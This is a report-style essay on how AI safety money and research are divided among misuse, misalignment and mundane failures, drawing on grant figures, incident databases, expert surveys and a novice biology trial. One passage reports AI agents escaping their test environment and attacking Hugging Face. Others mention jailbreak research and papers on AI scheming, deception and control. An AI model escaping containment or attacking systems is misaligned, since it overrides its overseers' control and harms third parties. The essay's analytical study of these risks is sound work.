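The stop sign story probably didn't create this field. The first papers on small changes to images presented them as a puzzle about how neural networks work and didn't mention security. Goodfellow and two colleagues then proposed limiting the size of the change because this gave researchers a simple problem with an easily calculated score, and they hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clear, measurable rules made follow-up papers easier to write. Chalkidis and Søgaard similarly explain gaps in AI safety research by the appeal of problems on which progress is easy. The stop sign story may have helped justify the work to reviewers and the public, but nobody has measured how much.

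No one has shown what research the field displaced. Gilmer and colleagues counted papers rather than grants, and the people who wrote those papers might otherwise have worked on something unrelated to safety. The neglected subjects are easier to identify. They include attacks that criminals already use and errors caused by moving an object in the background, which can make a model overlook other objects. Specialists in spam and malware had studied real attackers for years, but most of the newer research developed with little connection to their work.

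The best defence of the work is that it exposed a general weakness, whether or not a criminal would ever exploit it. Small changes to images showed that a program could recognise objects about as well as people did without processing images in a similar way, although before 2013 it would have been natural to assume otherwise. Goodfellow added that basic research of this kind might help security later. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that it could be good science but asked researchers to stop presenting it as protection for real systems. They also pointed out that researchers had not found the general solution they hoped for, since the best defences worked only against the kind of change they were built for.

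That was still true in 2026. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers have kept publishing defences that others soon break, including seven of nine from one leading conference in 2018 and all thirteen in a later review. Training models on attacked images helps, but it reduces their accuracy on normal images and doesn't protect them against other kinds of attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Researchers did learn from these failures to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

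### From stop signs to chatbots

By 2025 much of the field had moved to language models, where the attackers are more realistic. People do try to talk chatbots into giving dangerous instructions, and an attacker can hide commands in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. This shift is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it has made progress harder. Judging whether an answer is harmful is much harder than checking whether a model has mistaken a cat for a dog, and no formula limits what an attacker may write. Automated attacks could once find a model's worst errors, but people now often do better by hand, so a defence may look strong only because nobody skilled has tried to break it.

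Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view, that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but doubt that this protects anyone against the most determined attackers. They recommend separating security research from scientific research. A security paper should demonstrate a clear danger to a real system, even if nobody can measure the danger precisely, while a scientific paper can use an artificial problem as long as it is well defined. By that standard, the research on altered images was reasonable as science, but it was a mistake to judge its importance by the stop sign example.

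## How are AI safety money and effort divided now?

Funders rarely break down their AI safety spending by misuse, misalignment and mundane failures. Anyone who wants those shares has to estimate them from grant announcements, government programmes, company policies and counts of research papers, and the estimates differ depending on the source.

### The largest philanthropic funder

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives far more to AI safety than any other foundation. These totals come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*:

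| Grants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m so far |

The AI safety figures cover technical research, security, and recruiting and training people for the field. In both 2024 and 2025, they were more than five times the biosecurity figures. The 2026 figures are harder to compare because one is a forecast for the whole year and the other is a running total.

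Much AI safety money seems to fund work on misalignment. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches how to prevent misalignment. That grant is larger than all of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants for 2024 and 2025 combined. Coefficient Giving's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to undermine its overseers. Another $68 million over three years is for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and whose work could inform decisions about any of the dangers.

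Some of the AI safety money probably goes to preventing misuse, such as stopping people from talking a model into helping with a weapon. Coefficient Giving gives no figure for this. Even if every biosecurity grant in 2025 counted as work on misuse, about 41% of the AI safety money would also have had to go to misuse for it to receive half of the combined $416 million.

Counting all biosecurity work as work on misuse also overstates misuse's share. A 2026 call for proposals from Coefficient Giving describes several possible sources of biological catastrophe. AI could help malicious people make new weapons, but advanced AI systems might also use biotechnology harmfully themselves, which could be a case of misalignment. Well-meaning scientists could also cause a catastrophe, for instance by creating mirror bacteria, which are built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules and which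 immune systems might fail to recognise. As in Powell's public health example, detecting an outbreak early would help whatever its cause.

Some sources give a higher figure for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025, about $400 million, by adding up the public grants from two of its funds. One of these, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, also pays for governance and policy work, according to ResearchConnect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. The $351 million covers only technical work, security and building up the field, which probably explains most of the difference.

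There is no sign in these totals that misalignment has taken money from biosecurity. Both budgets roughly doubled in 2025 and have grown again since, and Coefficient Giving is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare. It is now limited mainly by staff time, so a good proposal could still go unfunded because nobody is free to investigate it.

Coefficient Giving has sped up its grant decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. A $10 million grant for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. This speed leaves less time to compare estimates and catch errors of judgment.

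The critics' complaint about terrorists and hackers therefore doesn't fit Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, though it could much more fairly be criticized for focusing on vivid scenarios. It says its work is urgent because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and none of the grants it highlights addresses a mundane failure such as faulty medical advice.

### OpenAI and the other developers

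The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, expects to spend at least $1 billion over a year. As Taylor explains in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, this covers medical research, jobs and community programmes as well as "AI resilience", the programme closest to AI safety. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, divides that programme into four areas:

- preventing engineered pandemics
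- protecting critical systems from cyberattacks
- keeping AI models truthful, reliable and under human control
- understanding how AI affects young people

When Zaremba wrote, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the programme, but he did not say how the money was divided among the areas. The pandemic and cyberattack work deals mainly with malicious users, so the list looks evenly balanced between misuse and other dangers. It leans more towards vivid scenarios, although research on truthful and reliable models could also reduce ordinary errors. Taylor's earlier list left out cyberattacks and included natural outbreaks in the planned biosecurity work.

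In September 2026 OpenAI itself committed another $1 billion to defence against cyberattacks. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers people who protect essential services subsidised access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, along with training and technical support. A discount on a company's own product is not a research grant, and it may cost the company less than its stated value. Including it in a total for safety research would make misuse look like the largest item after Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants.

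In 2023 the leading developers and several philanthropists also put over $10 million into a joint fund, the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. Judging by their titles, about six deal with biological threats or cyberattacks, three with the oversight of AI agents, and none with a mundane failure in a product already on sale. The critics' description fits these grants fairly well, but the grants total about 1.5% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025.

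### Britain's change of name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are misuse.

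The UK institute's work may not have changed much when it was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) writes that the original institute already aimed to tackle AI-assisted weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent system. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start (UKAuthority, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). In a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

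Work on bias seems to have lost more support than work on misalignment. The Computing article *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would shift its focus from bias and free speech to cybersecurity and crime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was disappointed by what it saw as a turn from safety towards national security.

Despite its new name, the institute launched a fund for research on misalignment later in 2025. The fund, described in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, so not all of this was British public money. The institute doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

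The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund fits the institute's new name more closely. The institute's *Grants* lists cyberattacks and misuse among the problems the fund supports research on, and mentions people who try to get round a model's safeguards. But the fund also covers failures of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. An earlier programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, paid for 20 projects on how AI could disrupt systems like these.

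| Programme | Amount | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | over $130m in preparation | Pandemics, cyberattacks, model safety, young people |
| Alignment Project | over £27m in its first round | Misalignment |
| Challenge Fund | up to £200,000 per project | Misuse, cyberattacks, safeguards, failures in critical systems |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 20 projects | AI in finance, healthcare and energy |
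| AI Safety Fund, latest grants | over $5m for 11 projects | Biological threats, cyberattacks, AI agents |

Besides making grants, the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, whose time could be divided quite differently from its grants. Its current mission statement, on the government's website, refers to "the risks posed by advanced AI" and mentions neither crime nor security.

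### Which dangers trigger action?

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. A framework might require stronger safeguards, for example, once a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, notes that the frameworks mostly concentrate on the same three dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
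- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI systems

Most contain no threshold for discrimination, however many people it affects. Silva mentions two exceptions. The chipmaker Nvidia requires an ethics committee to review cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination, and the AI company Cohere covers harm from ordinary use without malice.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar list. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess whether their most advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and whether they pose risks of loss of control or harmful manipulation. A person could direct the manipulation, or a misaligned system could do it unprompted.

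Weapons and cyberattacks therefore make up a larger part of these lists than of Coefficient Giving's grants. The vividness of the threats may be one reason, but thresholds for releasing a model also favour dangers that testers can detect in advance. A company can test before release whether a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, but discrimination in hiring may become visible only after many employers have used the model on thousands of applicants.

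The frameworks also cover only a small part of what companies do about safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched technical reports and similar documents from seven families of AI models, published between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the start, and most developers also dealt with factual errors. Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction gained attention mainly in the last two years. A developer can mention a subject without spending much on it, so the documents don't show how developers divided their budgets, but they do show that developers were considering mundane failures.

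### Counting research papers

Critics can most easily use the count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). The study covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025 from five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and six American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. The count divides credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their share of its authors.

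Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to medicine, finance, misinformation, false answers and other areas where they thought deployed AI posed high risks. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. The team concluded that the companies' safety research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release and severely neglects the dangers of products already in use.

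These percentages are shares of all papers on generative AI, not of safety papers. Safety and reliability accounted for only 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues also give the share of papers in each high-risk area that counted as safety research, from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. Together these figures imply that roughly one safety paper in six dealt with a high-risk area. That may still be too few, but the gap is much smaller than the percentages alone suggest.

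The keywords also missed some relevant work. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would have missed a paper about patients and diagnosis that contained none of them. The misinformation search included phishing and spam, which are misuse, so the results don't compare malicious use with mundane failures. The study also has no count of papers on bioweapons, which could have shown whether that subject had drawn attention away from other topics.

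One result suggests that companies do study failures that could drive customers away. Companies published 24 papers on false answers and coding errors, and universities published 28. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so these subjects made up about twice as large a share of company papers (1.6%, against 0.8% for universities). Medicine made up a larger share of university papers, with 53 from universities and nine from companies.

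Silva's newer count covers 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. An AI model classified 2,182 as mainly about AI safety, which Silva defined fairly narrowly as research on highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

Very few of these papers were directly about the most dramatic scenarios. There were 14 on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling systems that might be working against their overseers, and one mainly on biological risk. By contrast, 72% were about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended.

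This is evidence against the idea that bioweapon stories dominate academic research, but it is weaker evidence about where the money goes. Each paper was counted under one main subject, based on its title and abstract, so a paper on resisting attacks would not count as biological risk even if its purpose was to reduce that risk. The count also leaves out many reports that AI companies and nonprofits publish themselves instead of at conferences. A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices handle viruses may produce one paper and cost as much as dozens of studies that need only a computer.

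For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences. Their sources included the websites of 35 research groups and individual researchers. One author labelled each paper by hand with up to three risks. The table shows how often some of the safety labels appeared.

| Risk | Times used |
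|---|---|
| Designing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | 21 |
| Cyberattacks | 40 |
| Political destabilisation and coups | 20 |
| Jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) | 82 |
| AI pretending to share its trainers' aims | 33 |
| AI resisting shutdown | 34 |
| AI seeking power or resources as a step towards other goals | 120 |
| Hallucination (false answers presented as fact) | 48 |
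| Poor system performance | 114 |
| Robots and other physical systems in the real world | 154 |

Weapons, cyberattacks and coups together appeared 81 times, about half as often as the risks of physical systems such as robots. But some of the papers on ordinary failures are abstract. A study of a simulated robot that explores its surroundings unsafely may do little to help someone who got bad advice from a chatbot.

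The answer also depends on whether AI ethics counts as safety research. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, the most common ethics label was bias in automated decisions, which they used 843 times. In Silva's count, ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by 4,226 to 2,182 over the six years, although safety moved slightly ahead in 2025. Someone who looks only at papers about "AI safety" could wrongly conclude that researchers neglect unfair decisions about loans and jobs, because much of that research is labelled AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4% of the papers neither engaged seriously with the other field nor tried to combine ethics and safety.

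### Who pays to fix mundane failures?

The grant totals leave out most of what companies spend on making their own products work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, adjust models' outputs during and after training to make them behave better. At an assumed $500,000 per person, this work would cost $250 million a year, or about 70% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025. It helps a model follow instructions and answer accurately as well as refuse dangerous requests, so no one could assign the whole sum to a single danger.

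The same review estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. These are rough figures from a project that spent about two hours on each entry and left out misuse. The figures also don't show how much companies spend on mundane failures, since an engineer who reduces false answers may work on a product team.

Other institutions pay for similar work without calling it AI safety. Medical regulators review some diagnostic software, banks check the models they use for lending, and carmakers test driver assistance systems. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. Adding this spending to the grant totals could easily reverse the apparent balance between vivid and mundane dangers. It could also make people look better protected against mundane failures than they are, because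 spending on software checks doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch errors like the sepsis model's.

Research grants may not be enough to fill such gaps. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies have records of how people use their models and where the models fail, while outside researchers mostly have to rely on press reports and a few old collections of conversations. Companies also have reason to keep evidence of failures private, since it could help someone sue them. A foundation could double its grants for research on medical chatbots and still learn little if the companies didn't share their data.

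Commercial incentives also protect people from some mundane failures much better than others. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies work to reduce false answers because users need to trust the product. A chatbot that keeps people talking for hours, or does so much of their thinking that they lose skills, may be good for business. Chalkidis and Søgaard found two papers on addiction to AI and none on the loss of skills in the leading conference proceedings they searched. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on forming relationships with chatbots.

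The complaint that mundane dangers lose out is most convincing for these harms, because neither the large safety grants nor the companies' own interests seem to cover them well. The OpenAI Foundation's work on young people is a partial exception, though its share of the $130 million is unknown. But a small number of papers doesn't by itself show that research on these harms should get more money.

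## Do AI accidents cause more harm than AI misuse?

A shortage of research on a danger matters only if the danger does enough harm. The critics believe that mundane failures cause more expected harm than the attacks that get so much attention. Records of past cases can test only part of this belief, because expected harm includes harm that hasn't happened yet. A danger that has killed nobody so far may still have the higher expected harm.

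### Cases collected from the news

The AI Incident Database is a public list of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a case, usually by sending in a news article. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 109 new entries from February to April 2026, and the next *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 from May to July. Some entries describe older events, so the increase doesn't show that AI did a third more harm in the second period. In September 2026, for example, the database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who was arrested in 2022 for tracking his estranged wife with a network of licence-plate cameras.

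The database lists cases involving self-driving cars alongside those involving chatbots, and Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told TIME that this makes it very difficult to see trends. He and his colleagues built a tool, now MIT's AI Incident Tracker, in which an AI model reads the reports on each case and classifies it. According to the AI Incident Database, MIT's scheme records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. The model also assigns each case to one of 24 kinds of risk and rates the severity of 13 kinds of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) drew the 24 kinds of risk from dozens of earlier classifications.

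MIT gives these shares for all the reported incidents:

| Classification | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Intentional | about half |
| Happened before the system's release | 2% |
| High-risk use under the EU's AI Act | 26% |
| Use that the AI Act would prohibit | 5% |

Malicious actors are the largest of the tracker's seven broad categories, followed by failures and limitations of AI systems. MIT reports that the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by incapable or unreliable systems fell.

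Misuse makes up about half of the known cases and is growing, but the vast majority of malicious incidents are fraud, scams and the manipulation of particular people. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reports. These figures count against the critics only at face value, because recorded misuse is mostly petty crime and deception, and looks very little like the bioweapon plots they complain about.

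The severity ratings are less dependable than the categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two people with backgrounds in AI research each rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several AI models agreed with the pair's final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the two people had first agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. Anyone who used the tracker to argue that either accidents or attacks cause the worst incidents would be relying on ratings that another careful reader might well dispute.

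The AI Act's risk levels depend mainly on what a system is for, so they don't measure how much harm a particular incident caused. An AI tool that ranks job applicants can be high-risk under the law even if a particular mistake only caused one applicant to lose an interview.

### What reporters hear about

News coverage can make tornadoes seem deadlier than asthma, and a database built from news reports can mislead in the same way. A funder who looked for matches to a worrying story in such a database could find many simply because journalists chose to report stories like it.

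Of five cases on the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026, four involved a deliberate act. Two were about police officers who used licence-plate cameras to follow women they were involved with. Another was about a Florida man accused of making fake sexual images, and the fourth was about a student who had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on children in Zürich. The police or the courts had produced a public account of all four. The fifth case was a mistake in an Australian patient's medical record. Reporters can write about the arrest, the charge and perhaps the trial that follow a crime, but there is usually nobody to arrest when software makes a mistake.

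The medical error became public because the patient, Rebecca Green, found out about it. She had agreed to let an AI system transcribe her first appointment with a urologist, and it added a false claim that she took psychedelic mushrooms. Australia's national broadcaster published her story in August 2026, and the database added it a month later. The error caused her a lot of stress, and a false record of drug use could also affect how other doctors treat a patient. But a patient who never reads the record wouldn't know to tell a journalist about such an error.

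Suppose AI systems transcribe 10 million appointments a year and put a serious mistake into one record in 1,000, or 10,000 records in all. If reporters heard about two of those mistakes, the database would gain two entries, the same number as for two scams. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges a related problem: the tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI.

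News reports miss many cases of misuse too. People who fall for a scam may be too embarrassed to report it, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about a break-in. To correct the counts, a researcher would need to know what share of each kind of case becomes public. If reporters covered one misuse in 100 and one malfunction in 10,000, equal numbers in the database would mean that malfunctions were 100 times as common. Nobody knows the rates, so the database can't show whether accidents or misuse have done more harm so far. The database is better at showing which kinds of harm exist. Fraud and fake images are clearly common, and a funder who thought of misuse only as terrorism would overlook most of the known cases.

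### Counting attacks on computers

*AI Hacking Incidents* separately counts one kind of misuse, cyberattacks. It collects published reports of attacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 since the start of 2023.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
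| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The site grades 146 of the 289 attacks as confirmed, meaning that an AI company, a victim, a government or the main investigator stated that the attackers used AI. For another 110, a security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are only suspected. Only 57 of the attacks have sources from two or more independent publishers.

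The list also includes attacks that did little or no damage, such as a failed attempt in 2024 to deceive the password company LastPass with a clone of its chief executive's voice. An attempt like this counts as one entry, and so does a theft of millions of dollars. The total is therefore a better measure of how often attackers use AI than of how much harm they do with it. Some of those attackers would also have succeeded without AI.

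AI companies see misuse that never reaches the news. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. That is almost three times the number of attacks on the public list since 2023, and it comes from one company in one year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one attacker may have several accounts and a banned user may not have harmed anyone. But they suggest that public reports include only a small part of what attackers attempt.

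Anthropic also concluded that attackers no longer need technical sophistication to carry out every stage of an attack. If so, more people can now attempt one. This is some evidence that the rise on the public list is real, though security firms are surely also looking harder for signs of AI than they were in 2023.

### An accident that looked like an attack

During a test in July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this, so it was an accident in the usual sense, but it was also a dramatic cyberattack.

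A count of AI incidents could reasonably classify this event as misuse, alongside the work of hackers, if it groups incidents by type of harm, or as an accident, alongside the faulty medical record, if it groups them by what people intended. MIT's scheme could give a third answer because it records who caused the harm separately from whether the harm was intentional. If the classifier decided that the agents had attacked on purpose, the event would count as intentional even though no person had meant any harm.

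Within about a week, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) was citing the event as a reason to worry about what else could go wrong. A vivid accident can evidently attract attention without a malicious actor. News reports are therefore probably biased towards dramatic events of both kinds over mundane ones, and may favour misuse over accidents less than the shares in the database suggest.

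A funder might be right to raise their estimate of the danger from misalignment after this event. Like the accident at Three Mile Island, it was a warning as well as a striking story. Before July 2026, AI agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company was a hypothetical scenario. One event is weak evidence of how often such things will happen, but it shows that they can.

### What 272 experts expected

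The records can't settle the question, so the next best source is expert judgment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Alexander Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about the 24 kinds of risk that the tracker uses. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

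For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or comparable harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would also take practical, cost-effective measures against the risks.

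| Risk | Main cause | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, misalignment or malfunction | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Deliberate use | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | Structural | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | Accident | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | Structural | 16.6% | 7% |
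| False information | Accident | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The false information category covers only what AI systems get wrong inadvertently, since deliberate disinformation has its own category. It is the table's best match for a mundane failure such as bad medical advice. The experts thought false information less likely to cause a catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks, but the gap is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (9% to 18% for false information, 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks).

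Other mundane failures ranked lower, with overreliance and unsafe use 20th of the 24 risks by severity. Unreliable systems, the category that would include the sepsis model, weren't among the five most severe, though the experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. These rankings are evidence against the claim that mundane failures do more expected harm.

The experts' concerns don't fit the claim either. If vivid stories had distorted them, dramatic risks should rank higher as concerns than they do for severity, and mundane risks lower. But overreliance, a mundane risk, ranked eighth as a concern, which was higher than its rank for severity. The two rankings come from different groups, however, because all the experts could name any risk as a concern but estimated severity only in their own fields.

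Two of the risks that remained most dangerous with practical measures in place are not dramatic. The experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, and gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance. Both risks can arise without a malicious user or a malfunction, so a funder who compared only misuse with accidents would leave them out.

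### A misleading average

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by their average score on the five-point scale, and the scores are close. Weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49 and false information 3.44, so someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the two were about equally harmful.

But losses rise steeply from one level of the scale to the next. Severe harm means a financial loss of between $100 million and $10 billion, while catastrophic harm starts at $100 billion and goes beyond $10 trillion. Suppose a substantial harm costs $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion. A risk that is certain to be severe and a risk with an even chance of being substantial or catastrophic both score 4, but the expected cost is $1 billion for the first and about $500 billion for the second.

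With these invented costs, nearly all the expected harm comes from the chance of a catastrophe. It is about $210 billion for weapons and cyberattacks and $128 billion for false information, a ratio of 1.6 that the averages don't show. If both dangers responded equally well to research, as in the first worked budget, the best use of a new $200 million would be to spend about $125 million on weapons and cyberattacks and $75 million on false information, rather than everything on attackers.

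The categories also overlap, so any total for misuse or accidents is unreliable. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The dangerous capabilities category also covers harm from misaligned systems and unintended failures. Whether misuse or accidents look like the greater danger therefore depends on which of the two that category is counted under.

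The experts may also have counted harm differently from one another. According to MIT FutureTech, which hosts the study's charts, the question was how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years". A problem that costs $20 billion a year reaches the $100 billion threshold if an expert adds up the five years, but not if the expert pictures one event. One participant who wrote about discrimination estimated its cost in billions of dollars a year. Someone rating cyberattacks might more naturally have imagined a single disaster. If many experts pictured single events, the study understated mundane harms, which tend to be numerous and small.

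The experts also had to rate a risk that could do several types of harm by the highest level that applied, whether it was for deaths, money, privacy or democratic norms. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Axios nevertheless reported that the experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm that might kill millions of people. This is more vivid than the experts' answers support, since some of their 21% could be for a very expensive cyberattack.

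### Do the experts share the bias?

Expert estimates are a poor check on the influence of vivid stories if the experts have heard the same stories. Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that it may be easier to imagine how a security threat could become catastrophic than how a gradual social change could. In the experiment with the invented disease, how easily people could imagine an outcome affected how likely they thought it was, so the gap between the experts' estimates for weapons and for false information could partly reflect the bias the critics describe.

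The choice of experts could also have raised the estimates. The researchers tracked invitations to 826 people, of whom only 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, where specialists can think of the most ways for things to go wrong. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

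Most participants were not trained forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the threshold was 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues think their own results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms.

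A tenfold error would change some decisions. The experts' five-year estimate of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks works out at about 4.6% a year, well above the minimum of 0.5% that the $10 million project in the earlier break-even example needed. If the true five-year chance were 2.1%, the yearly chance would be about 0.4%, and the project would not break even.

Listing 24 dangers separately may have inflated the experts' estimates for all of them. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one such catastrophe within five years (1 − 0.9^18). Few people who expected that would still make long-term plans. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, since the same event could count under several headings and one catastrophe could make others more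 likely. They did not ask the experts for an overall probability. But the experts may have given too many dangers too high a probability, as the political specialists Philip Tetlock studied did.

The comparison between risks is more useful than the percentages, because inflating every risk equally would not change the best way to divide a budget. The experts ranked AI-assisted attacks somewhat ahead of misalignment and further ahead of most mundane failures, but a moderate bias towards threats that are easy to imagine could produce those gaps on its own. The study also did not ask how well research could reduce each risk. The experts expected practical measures to cut the chance of catastrophe by a little under half for both weapons and misalignment, but Saeri and colleagues gave them only one sentence describing those measures.

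### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

Bioweapons made with the help of AI are a standard example of a vivid scenario, and one part of the scenario can be tested in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks similar to the work of producing a virus. About half, chosen at random, had access to AI models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet.

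About 5.2% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could also have been due to chance. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

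This is much better evidence than a model's score on a written biology test. Chatbots can answer difficult questions about laboratory work, but the novices who used them still struggled in the lab. Some of the necessary skill seems to be in handling the materials, which is hard to learn from text.

However, the trial is less reassuring than its headline result. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial would probably have missed the effect if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13%. The models also dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. The participants were novices, whereas the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a US Army anthrax researcher.

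The number of people at each skill level affects how much it matters that a trial tests only novices. Suppose 10,000 novices want to make a biological weapon, each with a one in a million chance of succeeding, and ten trained scientists also want to make one, each with a one in 1,000 chance. Each group then has about a 1% chance of producing a weapon. If AI doubled only the scientists' chances, it would add as much danger as doubling only the novices' chances, but a trial with novices would detect none of it.

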